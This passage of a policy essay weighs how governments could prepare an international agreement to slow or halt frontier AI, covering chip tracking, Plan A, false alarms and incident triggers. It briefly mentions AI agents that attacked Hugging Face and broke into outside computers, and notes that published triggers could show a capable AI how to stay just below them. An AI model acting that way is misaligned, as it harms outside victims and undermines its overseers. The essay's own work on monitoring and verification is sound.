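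Governments would also have to choose what to measure. They can measure compute, but it only roughly indicates how dangerous a system is. They care more about abilities, but Barnett points out that benchmarks often miss important ones, which makes it hard to translate a score into a level of risk or set a clear threshold. They could also prohibit behaviour, such as an agent breaking into computers outside its test. Such a ban is easy to understand, but inspectors may learn of a violation only after it happens. A workable agreement might limit compute in advance and specify what happens if a prohibited behaviour occurs anyway.

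Coordinating on AI would be harder than the games in other respects. If one player bought too few chips, the others could buy more, whereas one state that trains a dangerous model could cause a disaster even if all the others comply. That state might also gain power over the others, which no player could do by buying fewer chips.

On the other hand, the stakes may be much higher. In Barrett and Dannenberg's model, the amount of uncertainty that cooperation can survive grows in proportion to the loss. If players stood to lose €150 instead of €15, cooperation could survive a range of uncertainty about 158 chips wide, which is wider than any group in the experiment faced. Governments that expected extinction might therefore cooperate despite great uncertainty, but few seem to expect it.

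Warnings about an uncertain threshold may still help, since Hurlstone and colleagues cite evidence that people contribute more when they face an uncertain threshold than when they face none. *‘Tipping points’ confuse and can distract from urgent climate action* (2024) argues instead that tipping points are too uncertain and abstract to trigger action or serve as goals for governments. Both are reasons to prefer thresholds that officials can check to warnings about a point of no return.

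### Acting early to keep the choice

Barnett argues that governments should act early because they can't tell when they will cross a threshold. He doesn't ask them to halt AI now. He wants them to take five steps that cost relatively little and would make a halt possible later:

- find existing stocks of AI chips, and require new chips to report their location in order to work;
- keep chip production in few places, partly by controlling exports of the equipment that makes chips;
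- pay for research on monitoring that can tell training from inference;
- make companies report their models' abilities, incidents and stocks of hardware, and protect whistleblowers;
- begin exchanging information with China, for example on the location of large data centres.

In the calculation above, if such steps cut the yearly loss from 20% to 10%, the chance of success after two years would be 0.24 instead of 0.19. Governments that never wanted a halt would have paid for an option they did not use, as people do with insurance.

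The best reply is that some of these steps have bigger drawbacks than they seem to. Export controls on chip-making equipment anger China, whose agreement any restraint regime needs. Barnett also suggests limiting direct sales of chips to small buyers, who would rent computing power instead. That would make chips easier to track, but it would give the largest cloud companies more power. A government that never knows where the threshold is could also use his appeal to uncertainty to justify one more precaution every year, without limit. His argument is therefore strongest for steps that governments would want anyway, such as incident reports and research on monitoring, and weaker for those that antagonise a partner.

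In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse give another reason for urgency, one that doesn't depend on hidden thresholds. They argue that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade, while human deliberation would speed up much less. They imagine history running ten times as fast, so that the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed that a decision within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier.

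They conclude that people can't leave every problem to future AI systems, even well-behaved ones. Some solutions, such as agreements to share power after AI surpasses people, are feasible only if people work on them beforehand. Their reasons that opportunities close early include precedents, time lags and the veil of ignorance (choosing rules without knowing one's own position under them). As long as neither the United States nor China can be sure of winning, each has some reason to want a deal that protects the loser. Once one of them is clearly ahead, it has less to gain from such a deal.

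Someone who expects AI to become a superb adviser could reply that waiting would raise the chance of success above 0.47. Better AI might design inspections that leak no secrets, or find terms that both governments accept. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that AI advice might help significantly. But systems clever enough to do this might also be dangerous, and by then governments would have to negotiate the agreement in a hurry. They would also have to trust the adviser, and each would have reason to suspect one built by its rival.

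In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge observed that people can easily change a technology while it is young, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, it has become so entrenched that change is slow and expensive. He thought forecasting would not solve this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, and recommended choices that people can easily correct later.

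The dilemma arguably overstates the trade-off between knowledge and control, because people can learn faster by testing models harder and can preserve control by keeping chips where inspectors can find them. Governments learned something about loss of control from the agents' attack on Hugging Face while frontier training still needed large, visible data centres. Collingridge's advice still holds, because a government that can correct its mistakes doesn't have to guess right the first time. But algorithmic progress might leave little time for corrections.

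### Plan A and its timing

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* is the most detailed recent proposal for what governments should do. It describes a future in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project presents this as a recommendation, not a prediction.

In the scenario, American presidential candidates debate five options in 2028. Kokotajlo explained these options to Lawfare. Plan D is to race. Plan C is to slow down by a few months while staying ahead of China. Plan B adds measures to slow China against its will, from strict export controls to sabotage or military strikes. Plan S is to shut everything down. Plan A, which the project prefers, is a deal with China under which AI research continues slowly and in public.

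Plan A would divide new data centres into two kinds. Some would only run models for customers, with connections between chips too slow for efficient training. The others would do all research and training, monitored by inspectors from several countries, and would publish everything they did. Outsiders could then check compliance, and companies in more countries could catch up, which would keep any one of them from dominating.

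Tom Davidson of Forethought worries that if the deal collapsed, all the computing power built in the meantime would be "dry tinder" for a much faster race. Kokotajlo roughly guesses that 100 times as much compute would make AI research go about ten times as fast. The project proposes making the new data centres easy to destroy, so that a broken deal would return everyone to the hardware they had at the start. Kokotajlo calls this a fail-safe and concedes that the plan could do without it at greater risk. The fail-safe would require rivals to destroy each other's property during a crisis without starting a war.

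Publication is a harder problem. The MIRI draft bans research into more efficient training, whereas Plan A would publish the results of that research to the world. Plan A's supporters can argue that openness makes cheating easier to notice and helps scientists find safety problems. But governments that start with a ban can still publish later, and nobody can withdraw a method once it is published. Quasi-option value therefore favours restricting the most dangerous methods first, unless secrecy turns out to make the agreement impossible to verify.

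In the scenario, the United States chooses its policy around the 2028 election, only a year or two before superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030. Kokotajlo himself expects superintelligence sooner, so on his own view the scenario's governments may act too late. He also told Lawfare that he may regret writing a scenario in which nothing important happens before the deal with China. He now thinks serious domestic rules should come first, because they are probably easier to pass and would make a deal more likely.

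### The case against haste

False alarms are one reason to go slowly. Suppose one new model in 50 is dangerous, and a test catches 90% of the dangerous models but also flags 10% of the safe ones. About 84% of its alarms would then be false. Mengesha notes that false alarms erode credibility and create pressure to relax standards. The usual answer is to match the response to the evidence. If an alarm proves false, a two-week pause and an outside review would be a nuisance, but shutting down an industry could discredit the whole effort. Limited responses are therefore worth having even if most alarms are false.

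Delaying advanced AI could also lead to deaths. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would mean around six million more people die. That is a terrible loss, and people who favour delay should acknowledge it. They reply that extinction would kill about eight billion people. Counting only people alive now, a year's delay would save more lives than it lost, on average, if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points. If delay merely handed the lead to a less careful developer, those six million deaths would not make extinction any less likely.

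A failed attempt can use up goodwill that a later one needs. If a failure today ruined any later attempt, governments would have to choose one moment and the figure of 0.47 would apply, but failure is seldom that final. If it only halved the chance that a second attempt two years later would succeed, trying now and again later would succeed with a probability of 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.096, or 0.37, compared with 0.19 for waiting alone. Waiting would be better only if it raised the chance of success in an open window above 0.72. The test ban negotiators failed repeatedly before 1963, but those attempts produced the draft that eventually succeeded. The risk of losing credibility is therefore a better reason to avoid exaggerated claims than to avoid negotiating.

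The hardest problem is rivals who do not stop. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025) argues that AI is harder to control than nuclear weapons because it is useful to every economy, hard to inspect and cheap to enter. Dasdan points to Russia and Ukraine, which went from dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years despite international talks on weapons. The paper is a preliminary working paper written with help from AI, and two countries at war are poor evidence of what rivals can agree on in peacetime. But Dasdan is right that repeated dealings support cooperation only when each side can see what the other does.

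Barnett answers that rivals have accepted intrusive inspections before. Under the START treaties, the United States and the Soviet Union allowed monitoring of nuclear sites despite deep mistrust. Governments may therefore tolerate inspectors, though missiles are easier to inspect than chips. Someone who thinks rivals will cheat has good reason to oppose a one-sided halt, but also has reason to want better verification soon.

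### Preparing before a crisis

Governments can do much of the useful work without agreeing on how close the danger is. Officials can draft texts now, as they did before the fastest past agreements. If the chance of success falls by 20% a year, an agreement that takes five months keeps 91% of the original chance, while one that takes 28 months keeps 59%. Drafts can leave the numerical limits blank, since the right limits may become clear in a crisis. They can also settle matters that don't depend on the crisis, such as who appoints inspectors, what inspectors may see and when the limits expire.

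With standing channels, officials don't have to find one another in an emergency. Mengesha warns that companies and governments would otherwise hold their most important conversations for the first time during a crisis, without knowing how the others reason. Channels also need shared rules, which other fields already have. The International Health Regulations set deadlines for reporting possible emergencies, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has a standard scale for describing accidents. The new channel between Washington and Beijing would be more useful if both sides agreed what counts as an incident and how quickly to report it. They could practise with invented cases, which would reveal misunderstandings while the stakes were low.

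Agreed triggers specify in advance what will happen after an observable event. Leading AI companies already have some, such as adding safeguards when a test shows that a model has a dangerous ability. But Mengesha notes that each company's triggers concern its own models and treat hazards separately. He proposes a public registry in which AI companies, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would file plans stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. A public authority would check the plans for gaps and conflicts, and a company might forfeit a bond if it failed to act as promised.

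If the trigger is an agent breaking into an outside organisation's computers, the plan might require the developer to stop the run, preserve every log, warn the victim within a day and admit independent investigators for as long as they need. After the July attack, the three outside investigators had six days at OpenAI, on terms that nobody had settled beforehand.

Companies have reasons to resist such a registry. A written trigger limits their freedom, and vagueness helps them bargain with regulators and competitors. Published plans might also show attackers, or a capable AI, how to stay just below the trigger. Mengesha would let the authority restrict access to the plans, which reduces that risk but makes it harder for the public to see whether companies keep their word.

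Verification tools need the earliest start. Lawyers can finish a treaty text in weeks if they have to, but Scher and colleagues think secure monitoring built into chips would take two to five years to develop. A frightened government could shorten that somewhat by spending more, but it could not skip the attempts to break the devices, because rivals would have no reason to trust untested ones.
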